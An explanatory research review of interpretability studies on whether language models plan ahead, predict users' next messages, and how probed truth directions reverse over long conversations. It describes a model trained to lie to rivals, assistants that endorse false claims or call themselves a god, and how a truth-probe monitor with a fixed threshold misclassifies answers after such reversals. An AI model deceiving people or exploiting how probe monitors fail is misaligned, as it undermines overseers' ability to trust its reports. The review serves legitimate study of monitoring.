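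The answer was unlikely to appear earlier, because the models did little better than chance on this task without written reasoning and so had to count first. A model could still have a different kind of plan, such as going through the list in order and then reporting the result. The researchers found some evidence of this, since probes could predict tokens further ahead in tasks with a regular procedure. On most other tasks, a probe's top five guesses included the right token more than half the time for the next two tokens, and accuracy declined after that.

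On questions of general knowledge and common sense, the probes could often predict the final answer within the first few tokens of reasoning. This signal was less accurate than the answer the model gave when it had to reply without reasoning, so Xu and colleagues describe it as a rough impression, not the result of a plan. They still used it to have Qwen3-32B skip its reasoning whenever the signal was confident. The model skipped reasoning on 16.2% of the common-sense questions and none of the digit problems, and average accuracy over all tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

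Dong and colleagues had tested multiple-choice answers on the same collection of common-sense questions. Their success is compatible with the failure on the digit task because a model can guess the answer to an easy question before it starts to explain.

### What kind of event comes next in a story?

A story has no correct answer, so it is closer to an open conversation. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues gave four open models the same request to write a long story and collected 500 stories from each. The models were versions of OLMo, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral with 24 to 32 billion parameters.

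Another language model, GPT-6 Sol, marked 23,355 main events in these stories, about twelve per story. It labelled each event as a change in a character's thoughts or feelings (internal), in a relationship (social) or in the outside world (world-state). An event could have several labels, so a confession that ends a friendship might be both internal and social. Three people checked the events in 30 of the OLMo stories, and a majority agreed with 91.9% of them. They also accepted 28.6% of the minor actions the researchers mixed in as difficult decoys, so the distinction between main and minor events is not sharp.

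These labels let the researchers compare stories with different plots and measure the horizon in events. At the end of each event, linear probes on the hidden state predicted which labels would apply to the next event, the one after it and so on. The researchers scored the probes by average precision. Suppose a probe ranks five points in a story by how likely a social event is to come next, and social events follow the points it ranked first and third. Precision is 1/1 at the first and 2/3 at the third, so average precision is 0.83. A constant guess would score 0.4, the share of points that a social event follows.

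For comparison, Jung and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on embeddings, vectors that summarise the meaning of a text. One text predictor used a single embedding of the story so far, and the other used the average of embeddings of its parts. For each horizon *h*, they calculated how far the hidden states beat the better of the two:

$$\text{advantage}(h)=\text{AP}_{\text{hidden}}(h)-\max\{\text{AP}_{\text{whole text}}(h),\ \text{AP}_{\text{parts}}(h)\}$$

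Here AP is average precision, averaged over the three labels. The table compares this advantage with the gain over a constant guess.

| Model | Gain over constant guess: next event | Two ahead | Four ahead | Advantage over text: next event | Two ahead | Four ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 0.229 | 0.141 | 0.094 | 0.090 | 0.027 | 0.026 |
| Qwen | 0.213 | 0.158 | 0.102 | 0.041 | 0.016 | −0.017 |
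| Gemma | 0.282 | 0.215 | 0.160 | 0.081 | 0.012 | −0.022 |
| Mistral | 0.190 | 0.112 | 0.075 | 0.081 | 0.008 | −0.019 |

In all four models, probes of the hidden states predicted the types of at least the next four events better than a constant guess. But they significantly beat both text predictors only for the next event. Four events ahead, the better text predictor outscored the probes in three of the four models. Beating a constant guess therefore doesn't show that a model's hidden states represent events that far ahead, because the story so far can make later events predictable. If two sisters haven't spoken for years, for example, some change in their relationship is likely before the end, whether or not the model has chosen one.

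The average gap between two events was only 344 characters, perhaps 80 tokens or a few sentences, so the hidden states may contain only the gist of what the model is about to write. That is still further ahead than a probe can usually predict exact words. In ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes for the token eight positions ahead did no better than a guess based on word frequency.

A better text predictor might reduce the hidden states' advantage in predicting the next event. In three of the models, an embedding of only the last three sentences did slightly better than either of the main text predictors, but worse than the hidden states (0.622 against 0.701 in OLMo). Jung and colleagues did not test a capable language model that reads the story and guesses what comes next, which would be a harder baseline to beat than a simple classifier trained on a few hundred stories.

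### Steering a story towards relationships

Jung and colleagues then took the direction that their probe used to predict a social event and added it to OLMo's hidden states at every token of a new story. They tested six strengths, with 100 stories per condition. At the second-highest strength, adding the direction raised the share of social events by 17 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24. At the highest strength, the share rose by 26 points and fell by 33, but seven of the 100 stories steered towards social events contained no main events. A random direction of the same size lowered the share by 7 to 8 points, so disturbing the model explains part of the fall but none of the rise.

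The same steering method failed in Gemma, although the probe had predicted social events about equally well in both models. In a pilot with 30 stories per condition, weak steering had no clear effect. Stronger steering reduced social events whether it pushed towards or away from them, because the stories became incoherent. At the two highest strengths, no story contained a recognisable event. Predicting a property well therefore doesn't guarantee control over it, though a different layer or method might have worked in Gemma.

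The success in OLMo is also hard to interpret because the researchers added the direction throughout the story. The direction might represent relationships as a theme. Adding it would then increase the share of social events even if the model never used the direction to prepare for one. A more precise experiment would add the direction only at the end of one event and check whether the next event changes.

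### The next paragraph

A label such as "social" gives little information about what will happen. In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the next paragraph as text. They took the hidden states of Llama-3.2-3B at the break between two paragraphs and decoded them in two ways. In the first, they copied the states into the same model with an otherwise empty prompt and let it generate text. In the second, they used a linear map to convert the states into a vector, which a separate decoder turned into text. They compared the results with the paragraph the model had originally written by measuring the similarity of their text embeddings.

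| What produced the guess | Average similarity to the original paragraph |
|---|---|
| Model with an empty prompt | 0.20 |
| Model with the copied hidden states | 0.43 |
| Model with the first five tokens of the paragraph | 0.50 |
| Linear map and decoder | 0.55 |
| Model with the whole preceding text | 0.82 |

The hidden states at the break were about as informative as the first five tokens. With the linear map, 76% of the guesses were at least in a related field, but only 3% shared moderately detailed facts with the original. With the copied states, those figures were 43% and 15%.

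An empty prompt is an easy baseline to beat, because a hidden state that encoded only the document's topic, and nothing about what came next, would still help the model write a paragraph closer to the original. A fairer baseline would include a few keywords from the preceding text.

The researchers also tried to predict an outline of the whole document from the end of the prompt. About half of the predicted outlines matched the real one's subject at least moderately well, but only 24% shared even minimal details with it. The prompts specified a title and the topics to cover, so a probe could find the subject even if the model had no plan.

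The most informative experiment tested when the next paragraph becomes readable from the model's hidden states. Pochinkov and colleagues had the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 write two paragraphs on different subjects, such as blockchain and ancient Mayan architecture. They copied hidden states from positions around the paragraph break into an empty prompt and compared the resulting text with the second paragraph. The average similarity was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it.

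The researchers chose both subjects beforehand, so the model presumably had the second subject in its prompt while it was writing about the first. It seems to have retrieved the second subject at the break, when that subject became relevant. But a copied hidden state can't draw on earlier positions through attention, so the method would miss a plan that the model spread over several tokens.

### Continuations the model did not take

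In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model also represents correct continuations that it doesn't write. They trained small models to find routes through random networks of points. Each prompt listed a network's connections in random order. The network contained two correct routes and a decoy, which shared no points along the way. When a model gave one correct route, they checked whether its hidden states from the prompt also contained information about the other.

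They wanted to avoid training a probe, because a probe can work out things that the model hasn't. Instead, they compressed the hidden states and the routes into short codes and calculated the mutual information *I* between them, which measures how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about the other. They then compared the unused correct route with the decoy:

$$R=\frac{I(Z_{\text{prompt}};\,Z_{\text{unused route}})}{I(Z_{\text{prompt}};\,Z_{\text{decoy}})}$$

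A ratio above 1 means that the hidden states contain more information about the unused route. With ordinary training, the ratio was 7.6 for short routes and 1.45 for longer ones. The model was also less accurate on the longer routes (60%, against 92% on short ones). Training the models to predict several tokens at once changed the ratios to 6.3 for short routes and 1.8 for longer ones.

The hidden states evidently distinguish correct routes from incorrect ones, but this doesn't show that the model considered the second route as an alternative. To find any route, the model has to work out which points lead to the goal, and that would identify the points on both correct routes.

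The same study found that how far ahead the models represent their output depends on the task. In texts generated from an artificial grammar, the prompt's hidden states contained about a fifth as much information about the tenth token after the next one as about the next token. On the short routes, they contained more information about the second point than about the first, which suggests that the models worked backwards from the goal.

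*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) shows how easily a probe can seem to find a rejected alternative. Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, read a set of rules and chose between two actions, each of which led through several states to a reward. The model answered with a single letter, and Sion probed for a state on the branch it had rejected. Sion first planned to probe for the last state on that branch, but in all 300 pilot puzzles this state had the lowest reward in the prompt, so a program that only compared numbers could have found it. Sion therefore switched to the second state on the branch.

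Sion fixed the probe and the criterion for success in advance and ran the test once, on 293 pairs of related puzzles. The probe had to identify the state in both puzzles of a pair. It did so in 2.0% of pairs, compared with 2.8% (1 in 36) expected from random guessing among six candidates and 19.5% for a baseline that used a few features of the text and the model's choice.

Follow-up checks showed that the same kind of probe couldn't reliably find even names printed in the prompt, so this failure wasn't evidence that the information was missing. A better probe got 68.8% of pairs right. But there were only two states at that depth, one on each branch, so identifying the state on the chosen branch was enough to find the other by elimination. A control that did this got 81.8% right.

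Sion then built pairs of puzzles that rule out this trick. The rejected branch splits into two continuations, and the puzzles in a pair differ in which of them leads to a reward. The model's choice and the vectors that represent the two candidates are identical in both puzzles. A predictor that uses only these must give the same answer for both puzzles and can be right for only one, so its accuracy can't exceed 50%. Sion's probe also used the hidden state just before the model's answer, which could differ between the two puzzles. It scored 52.1%, not significantly better than chance, although the same probe identified the continuation of the chosen branch 75.6% of the time.

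When the prompt gave the differing rules before it introduced the candidates, the vectors for the candidates could reflect those rules, and accuracy on the rejected branch rose to 70.3%. The order of sentences in the prompt can therefore affect whether a probe finds an alternative. Sion treats all the results from the redesigned puzzles as exploratory and doesn't conclude that the model lacks a representation of the rejected branch.

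The two studies also differ in that the unused route in Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' networks was as good as the one the model gave, whereas the rejected branch in Sion's puzzles was worse. In the puzzles, the model therefore had little to gain from tracking that branch's details. A conversation is more like the route task, because the user may choose a continuation to which the model assigned a lower probability.

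## Can the model anticipate what the user will say?

A model that prepares a rhyme is predicting text it will write itself, but the user's next message comes from someone else. If the software follows the model's reply with the marker that opens a user's message, the network will write that message too, which shows what it predicts the user will say.

Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026), in *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, used this method on eleven open models. Each model answered a question and then continued in the user's role. GPT-5.4-mini judged whether the result was a genuine follow-up, one that reacted to or built on something specific in the conversation. A repeated prompt, an unrelated new task or more of the assistant's answer didn't count.

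In one exchange, the user asked how many opponents John lost to if he arm-wrestled 20 people and beat 80% of them. Qwen3.5-27B correctly answered four. Then, in the user's role, it repeated the question verbatim, which the judge rejected. GLM-4.7 did better in an exchange where it had written a short and a long cover letter for a job at Google. In the user's role, it wrote, "The concise version is too long. Please shorten it further."

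### Accurate answers, few follow-ups

Eight of the models were from the Qwen3.5 family, with 0.8 to 397 billion parameters. The others were OpenAI's two gpt-oss models and GLM-4.7. The main tests used greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most probable next token. The table shows results for six of the Qwen models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and IFBench, a set of tasks with precise instructions. It also includes results at temperature 1, where each token is drawn according to the probability the model assigns it.

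| Qwen3.5 model (parameters) | Maths answers correct | Follow-ups on maths: greedy | Temperature 1 | Follow-ups on instructions: greedy | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 41.6% | 1.0% | 13.7% | 3.0% | 27.7% |
| 2 billion | 62.2% | 0.0% | 4.7% | 0.7% | 21.7% |
| 9 billion | 89.5% | 0.5% | 7.7% | 2.0% | 36.0% |
| 27 billion | 95.8% | 0.0% | 22.0% | 1.0% | 30.7% |
| 122 billion | 95.9% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 0.7% | 25.3% |
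| 397 billion | 96.8% | 0.8% | 18.0% | 9.7% | 43.7% |

With greedy decoding, five of the eight Qwen models wrote no genuine follow-ups on the maths problems. The typical failure differed by model family. Qwen models mostly repeated the prompt, gpt-oss models repeated or continued the assistant's answer, and GLM-4.7 often wrote a plan for answering the question again.

There were exceptions on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, where Qwen3.5-9B wrote genuine follow-ups 13.1% of the time and the gpt-oss models 17% to 21%. The gpt-oss figures may be too high, because the judge accepted one message that was the model's own reasoning about whether a molecule is chiral, including the marker that introduces hidden reasoning.

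The judge agreed with human reviewers in 90.5% of the cases they checked, but the measured rate can depend heavily on which judge is used. On one set of real conversations, gpt-oss-120b's rate was 43.0% with a smaller judge and 16.1% with GPT-5.4-mini. Comparisons between model families are therefore less certain than the near-zero rates.

Greedy decoding can also understate the probability a model gives to follow-ups. Suppose a model gives a 10% probability to repeating the prompt and spreads the other 90% over hundreds of follow-ups that all begin differently. Greedy decoding will repeat the prompt every time, even though a follow-up is nine times more likely. Sampling at temperature 1 reflects the model's predictions better. With it, Qwen3.5-27B's rate of genuine follow-ups rose from 0% to 22% on maths and from 1.5% to 35.9% on the science questions. But gpt-oss-120b stayed at 0.1% on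 maths, and no model in the table wrote genuine follow-ups even half the time.

The rates also didn't rise steadily with model size. On maths at temperature 1, the smallest Qwen model's rate was about four times that of the 122-billion-parameter model. What makes a model good at solving problems evidently doesn't make it good at writing the user's reaction.

Some of these low rates may be realistic, since someone who has just received the right answer to a maths problem has little reason to discuss it and may well leave or ask something else. The judge would reject a new question, but only about 1% of the outputs were new questions, so these rejections don't explain the low rates. Few people would repeat the question word for word after getting a correct answer.

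### Changing the reply

If the generated message reflects the assistant's reply, changing the reply should change the message. Shekkizhar and colleagues first cut off at least the last quarter of each reply. On maths problems, this raised the rate of genuine follow-ups from 1.0% to 55.0% for GLM-4.7 and from 0.0% to 24.2% for gpt-oss-120b, while Qwen3.5-27B's rate stayed at zero. A typical message was a request to complete the answer.

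The paper gives two figures for gpt-oss-20b's normal rate on the hard science questions, 1.0% and 20.7%, so its 18.7% rate with shortened replies could be a large rise or no rise at all. The result for gpt-oss-120b is less ambiguous, because its rate rose to 65.7% from a normal rate of 17% or 21%, depending on the table.

Another test added a short question, such as "What do you think?", to the end of a reply. Adding one to a poem about a eucalyptus tree led GLM-4.7 to write a user message complaining that the user had asked for at least 350 words. On the instruction tasks, gpt-oss-120b's rate rose from 1.3% to 25.7%. GLM-4.7 changed 99% of its messages, but its rate barely moved. Qwen3.5-27B changed only 6.3% of its messages. The largest Qwen model's rate fell.

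These controls show that some models use the content of the reply when they write the user's message. They are weaker evidence that the models can anticipate what a person will say, because a model needs no information about the reader to write a request for the rest of an unfinished sentence.

### Does chat training reward predicting the user?

Chat models may write poor user messages because their developers never trained them to write good ones. In training, a loss measures how badly the network predicted each token, and the software adjusts the weights to reduce it. For chat training, developers often use a masked loss:

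$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_t m_t\,\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

Here $m_t$ is 1 for tokens in the assistant's messages and 0 for all others. If a user writes "Make it Saturday" and the assistant replies "Done", the network receives both messages as input, but training adjusts it based only on how well it predicts "Done".

This practice is common. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a comparison of open datasets for training chatbots, used it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends it on the grounds that predicting the user's question wastes training signal. Anyscale's *Instruction tuning* describes a service that always does it, while Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists it as a setting developers can switch on. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two versions of a model, one trained on every assistant message and one trained only on the last assistant message and its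 reasoning.

Some developers train on users' messages. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), for example, reverses the mask to build models that imitate users. Shekkizhar and colleagues had no access to the eleven models' chat-training data, so it isn't known which method the developers used.

A model trained with a masked loss can still have learned to predict what people write. *Pearl-Chat* (2026), a small model for Luganda, followed the usual order. It first learned to predict every token in a large collection of text, and its developers applied the mask only in the later chat training. In the first stage, large models probably train on many forum threads and interviews, but few with the marker that opens a user's message in a chat. A model could therefore have useful information about how people respond and still write nonsense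 after that marker.

Masking doesn't remove every incentive to anticipate the user. Wu, Morris and Levine's analysis of training implies that the loss on a later reply can also change how the network processes an earlier one. If preparing for a likely objection during the earlier reply improves the later one, training can reward that preparation without scoring a prediction of the objection. This can only happen if the training conversations have more than one turn.

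The near-zero rates are therefore weak evidence that the models' hidden states lack information about the user's next message. Shekkizhar and colleagues likewise describe their results as claims about what models write rather than what they represent. Even a perfect follow-up wouldn't show that the model had anticipated the user's message while writing its own reply, because it writes that message after finishing the reply and could work out a likely reaction then, with the whole text available.

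### Training for collaboration

Shekkizhar and colleagues also tested whether training can change the follow-up rate. They used an existing method that rewards a reply for how well a simulated conversation goes afterwards, rather than for the reply alone. From 200 hard maths problems, they produced about 5,000 multi-turn training examples. They then trained one copy of Qwen3.5-2B to imitate the assistant's messages and another by reinforcement learning. Neither copy was trained on the user's messages.

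| Qwen3.5-2B | Maths answers correct | Follow-ups: instructions | Hard science questions | Real health conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.9% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 36.7% |
| Imitation | 40.3% | 48.0% | 46.0% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.4% | 10.0% | 9.1% | 46.5% |

The training may have changed the replies as well as the follow-ups. A collaborative assistant may end a reply with a question, which makes it easier to write a sensible user message. The health conversations rule this out, because the model continued from replies already in the transcript. On those conversations, imitation raised the rate by 17.7 percentage points, much less than on the instructions and science questions. Reinforcement learning raised it by 9.8 points, slightly more than on those two sets.

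Before any collaborative training, the small model wrote a genuine follow-up in more than a third of the health conversations, compared with 1% or 2% of the benchmark tasks. A conversation that already has several user messages gives the model much more to continue.

It's less clear why the training worked. Imitation lowered the model's maths accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, so it evidently disrupted some established behaviour, possibly including the habit of repeating the prompt. Seeing conversations with several turns might have the same effect. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by training another copy on equally long conversations that don't reward collaboration.

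### Forecasting the kind of message

A forecast can be useful without containing the user's exact words. It may be enough to know that the user is likely to complain. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) tried to predict this from logs of real conversations with ChatGPT. They sorted users' messages by whether they moved the conversation forward, cleared up an ambiguity or dealt with a misunderstanding, for instance by correcting the assistant.

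They then trained Llama-3.1-8B to predict the category of the user's next message before seeing the assistant's reply. They measured how often a model rated a case where the category occurred higher than one where it didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. The trained model scored 0.61. GPT-4o-mini, given only a prompt and a few examples, scored 0.51.

A user's next message is hard to predict because the same request can lead to thanks or a complaint, depending on the reply. But some requests, such as a piece of code with no instructions, cause trouble almost whatever the assistant does. Past trouble also predicts more trouble. About 12% of conversations opened with a message that dealt with a misunderstanding, and after such an opening, the user's next message also dealt with one 30% of the time. A count of earlier complaints would therefore be a useful baseline for any probe that predicts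 the next one.

Shaikh and colleagues also used the forecasts to decide when Llama-3.1-8B should ask the user a question. On a benchmark of requests from the same logs, the model behaved appropriately in 54.5% of cases, compared with an average of 23.2% for models without the forecasts. The comparison favours their method because they chose the benchmark's requests with similar forecasters. Still, the models without forecasts asked a question in only 2.2% of the cases that called for one, so if they anticipated the misunderstandings, they rarely acted on it.

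### From a state of mind to the next few messages

*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested a longer forecast, using conversations between people from counselling, emotional support and attempts to persuade someone to donate to charity. In one task, models read part of a conversation and identified what a speaker believed, wanted, intended, felt or knew, or how much they trusted the other person. In the other, models received only a description of these six states and had to choose the real continuation from four options. Each continuation was about four messages long and included both speakers.

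Most of the fourteen models were good at identifying mental states but very bad at picking the right continuation. GPT-5 scored 93% to 95% on the first task but only 15% to 17% on the second, where guessing would give 25%. The exception was Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 80% to 87% on the second task. A professional counsellor got all 20 sampled counselling items right.

A score well below 25% is worse than guessing, so something must have drawn the models towards the wrong options. GPT-4o had written those options to resemble the real continuation but match a different state of mind, and such polished text may look more plausible than real speech, with its hesitations and half-finished sentences. When the researchers replaced the wrong options with excerpts from unrelated conversations, accuracy rose to between 50% and 95%.

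Another problem is that what a person says next can depend on what the supporter suggests, which can't be known from the description. In one of the paper's examples, the description says that someone wants an ex-partner to stop contacting them and intends to block the ex. In the real continuation, the supporter suggests sending a formal letter, and the person calls this an excellent idea. None of the four options mentions blocking anyone.

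Gemini 3 Pro's high scores show that the options usually contained enough clues to identify the right answer, but some of these clues may not have been about the speaker. In one published excerpt of its reasoning, the model considered how people usually construct datasets of this type, which helps on a multiple-choice test but not in a conversation.

Yadav and colleagues hid the conversation to stop models from choosing an option that merely continued the topic. A chatbot, though, always has the transcript. On a sample of 100 items, giving Gemini 2.5 Pro the conversation as well as the description raised its accuracy from 27.9% to 65.0%. GPT-5 reached only 22.5% with both, so the missing conversation can't account for all the low scores.

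### Hearing the next word

All these experiments measured models' outputs. The most direct evidence from hidden states comes from speech models that listen and talk at the same time. In *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering*, Chang, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied PersonaPlex, which processes the user's speech and its own in steps of about 0.08 seconds. It has to produce an output at every step, so it mostly outputs silence while the user is talking.

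The researchers applied the model's final output step to hidden states from its intermediate layers, to see which words those layers favoured. In one recording, a user asked about the "pros and cons" of renewable energy. After "pros", the intermediate layers favoured "and", and after "and" they favoured "con" and "cons". The model was silent throughout, so it wasn't preparing to say these words itself. The predictions were sometimes wrong. For example, after "explain" the layers favoured "why" and "how", but the user's next word was "their".

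These examples are a small selection, but Chang and colleagues also measured the pattern across 100 recordings by calculating the probability that the intermediate layers gave to the next fragment of the user's speech. This probability was high while the user spoke and fell quickly once the user stopped. As the model began to reply, the same layers gave more probability to its own output instead.

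Anyone who has heard "pros and" can guess "cons", so this is ordinary next-word prediction applied to another speaker. It doesn't show that the model knew what the user wanted to ask. The horizon is also far shorter than in the other experiments:

| Study | What counts as the future | How far ahead | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | The user's next word or fragment of sound | Usually less than a second | Intermediate layers |
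| Shekkizhar and colleagues | Any plausible reaction from the user | One message | Generated text |
| Shaikh and colleagues | The category of the user's message | One message, before the reply to the current one | Scores from a trained forecaster |
| Yadav and colleagues | The real continuation, among four options | About four messages, from both speakers | Multiple-choice answers |

In the speech study, when a user interrupted PersonaPlex, its intermediate layers took about 0.6 seconds to start predicting the user's speech again. The researchers tested whether the model missed words during this delay, using questions that began with the most important word, such as "Banana is a yellow fruit, right?" It answered 49% correctly when it had been silent beforehand and 28% when the question interrupted it.

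They then calculated the average difference between the model's hidden states while listening and while speaking, and briefly added this difference when an interruption began. Accuracy rose to 45%, and the share of replies that named the first word rose from 40% to 72%. Two other speech models also improved.

This shows that the listening state helps the model take in what the user says. It doesn't show that predicting the user's words helps, because nobody could have predicted the interruption's first word, "banana". The added direction contains everything that differs on average between listening and speaking, and it also made the model pay more attention to the start of the interruption. The extra attention alone could explain why the model registered the word.

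## Internal signals can change meaning during a conversation

A probe can track a property through a long conversation only if its learned direction means the same thing at turn 20 as at turn 1. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, using a direction that separates correct from incorrect answers. Within a few turns, the direction could reverse, so that false answers about the conversation's topic scored as true and true ones as false.

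### A direction for facts and a score to track it

The researchers had a language model write yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was correct. A probe that only detected the word "Yes" would be right half the time. They gave the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and saved the hidden state at the answer. They supplied both answers to see how the model represents an answer it would never give.

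A logistic regression then learned to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, using 90% of the questions. Its score φ(*q*, *a*) is the log-odds that *a* is the correct answer to *q*, so a score of 3 corresponds to a probability of about 95%. To follow the direction through a conversation, the researchers added test questions after each turn and calculated a margin:

$$\text{margin}=\sum_{i}\left[\phi(q_i,a_i^{+})-\phi(q_i,a_i^{-})\right]$$

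Here $a_i^{+}$ is the correct answer and $a_i^{-}$ is the incorrect one. The table gives invented scores for two questions, before and after a conversation in which the assistant praises the healing power of chakras (energy centres in some spiritual traditions).

| Question | Correct answer, before | Incorrect answer, before | Correct answer, after | Incorrect answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
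| Can opening a chakra heal a broken bone? (No) | 3 | −2 | −2 | 1 |
| Can someone with open chakras catch a cold? (Yes) | 2 | −1 | −1 | 3 |

Before the conversation, the margin is 5 + 3 = 8. Afterwards it is −3 − 4 = −7, because each incorrect answer now scores higher than the correct one.

The margin doesn't change when both answers' scores shift by the same amount. If every score in the "before" columns fell by 4, the margin would still be 8, but all four scores would be negative and a monitor with its threshold at zero would classify every answer as false. Something similar happened in one of the real conversations, where all the answers moved somewhat towards the false side in addition to the reversal.

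### Opposite day

In the first test, a three-turn conversation, a user announced that it was opposite day, and the assistant then said that the Fortune 500 companies are based in Antarctica and that the Earth is larger than the sun. The margin for other science questions shrank after the announcement and became negative after these false statements. A direction for ethical answers also reversed, and both results appeared in Qwen3-14B as well.

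This doesn't necessarily mean that the model's representation of the facts changed. In an ordinary conversation, the correct answer is also the one the assistant should give, so a probe trained on such conversations could be detecting either correctness or what the assistant should say. These differ on opposite day, when the assistant should give an incorrect answer.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, isolates this problem in a small game. A prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu measured each probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and 0 means a perfect reversal. On the ally trials, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so training a probe to find either one gives the same probe. On the rival trials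 they are always opposites, which means that

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{required answer}}=1-\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}$$

In a Gemma-2-9B model that had learned to lie to every rival, a truth probe trained on ally trials scored 0.006 on rival trials. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same hidden states. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may have been reading a copy of the bit from the prompt. Still, the result shows that a reversed score is not evidence that the model no longer represents the truth.

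Lampinen and colleagues used a similar remedy. For all their later experiments, they trained the direction on ordinary and opposite-day versions of each question together, with labels that followed the real answers.

### Reversals on the topic of the conversation

They then tested this stricter direction on two longer conversations. One came from a published exchange about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the assistant talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. Gemma had not generated either conversation, so the researchers replayed them as if it had.

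In both, the margin for general facts stayed roughly stable, while the margin for questions on the topic became negative. The answers that Gemma itself favoured changed in much the same way:

| Questions | Correct with no conversation | After opposite day | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
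| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The change is visible in Gemma's answers to these questions, even without a probe. The hidden states show that the model also changes how it represents both possible answers, including the answer it doesn't choose.

The consciousness questions are less convincing evidence because the researchers had to decide which answers were factual. They treated the model's denial that it has qualia, or subjective experiences, as factual, which is open to dispute. The chakras conversation mostly avoids this problem.

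### What sets off the reversal

The researchers also held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, keeping the user's side as close to the original as possible. The direction reversed in a similar way, so the reversal doesn't seem to depend on whether the model wrote the assistant's earlier messages.

In a third conversation, two copies of a language model argued about whether they were conscious. The margin swung back and forth as the speakers alternated, which is hard to reconcile with a lasting change in what the model represents as true.

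A late correction had a weaker effect. The researchers extended the chakras conversation with an exchange in which the user asks for a review and the assistant criticises its own earlier claims. The topic margin recovered substantially but remained below zero, so the earlier turns still had some influence. Unexpectedly, the margin for general facts also fell, even though Gemma's answers to those questions barely changed and 94.8% were still correct.

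Fiction changed the direction much less than the conversations did. After the assistant had written a story about a civilisation inside the sun, the margin for questions about the story hardly moved. It moved somewhat more after a story in which a language model named Gemma becomes conscious. This suggests that the reversal depends on the assistant presenting the claims as its own. The comparison is imperfect because each story was a single long reply, while the conversations built up over several turns.

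The reversal was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change, perhaps because it makes less use of context. In the largest model, the reversal appeared around layers 24 to 26, where general facts first became reliably readable. It persisted through the later layers, so it isn't confined to the last few, which prepare the next word.

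### The same push, a different effect

Lampinen and colleagues couldn't use their main direction to test what causes the model's answers, because they measured it after the answer was already in the text. For steering, they found another direction, at the last token before the answer, that predicts whether the correct answer is "Yes".

With no earlier conversation, adding this direction made Gemma more likely to answer "Yes", as expected. Adding it after the consciousness conversation also made "Yes" more likely, but adding it after the chakras conversation made "No" more likely. A developer who had tested the intervention only in the consciousness conversation would have missed the reversal.

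Steering can also fail over a long conversation without changing sign. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) used several methods to make Qwen3-8B express a chosen concept over 20 turns, with all settings tuned on the first turn. The share of replies that were fluent and expressed the concept fell from 36% to 10% for CAA, an established steering method, as the model got stuck repeating itself. It fell from 93% to 80% for the paper's own method and from 91% to 71% for a plain system prompt.

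One likely reason is the key-value cache. Each steered token leaves altered keys and values in the cache. The model attends to these in later turns while the software is still adding the steering vector, so a strength that was right for the first turn may be too much by the tenth.

### Has the model changed its mind?

Whether the chakras conversation changed Gemma's beliefs depends partly on what counts as a belief. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) defines a belief shift as a change in a model's stated answers or actions after it has taken in more context. Gemma's fall from 77.8% to 0% on the chakra questions easily meets that definition, but a model that was only playing a role could meet it too. The forum post *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* argues that current measures can't distinguish a model that believes something from one that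 is role-playing the belief.

Lampinen and colleagues favour the role-playing interpretation, and their best evidence is the argument between two speakers. However, playing a role doesn't always have this effect. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, instructed Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures such as Darwin. The model adopted the right identity every time. But a truth probe scored false claims the character would have believed, such as the existence of the luminiferous aether, only slightly higher than other false claims on the same topics.

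On a scale where typical false statements score 0 and true ones score 1, fine-tuning the model to play the characters added 0.05 to the probe's scores for false claims the characters believed. Fine-tuning a model on harmful advice added 0.28 to the scores for false claims that denied or excused historical atrocities, so the smaller shift wasn't simply due to an insensitive probe.

The different results are more likely to come from the role each model was playing than from where the test statements appeared. Sturgeon and colleagues' model was following an instruction to play someone else, whereas Gemma's conversation contained many messages in which the assistant made the claims as itself. Sturgeon and colleagues also mostly placed the test statements in the user's message, while Gemma's test answers were in the assistant's, but this probably doesn't explain the results because placing the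 statements in the assistant's message made no significant difference in their study.

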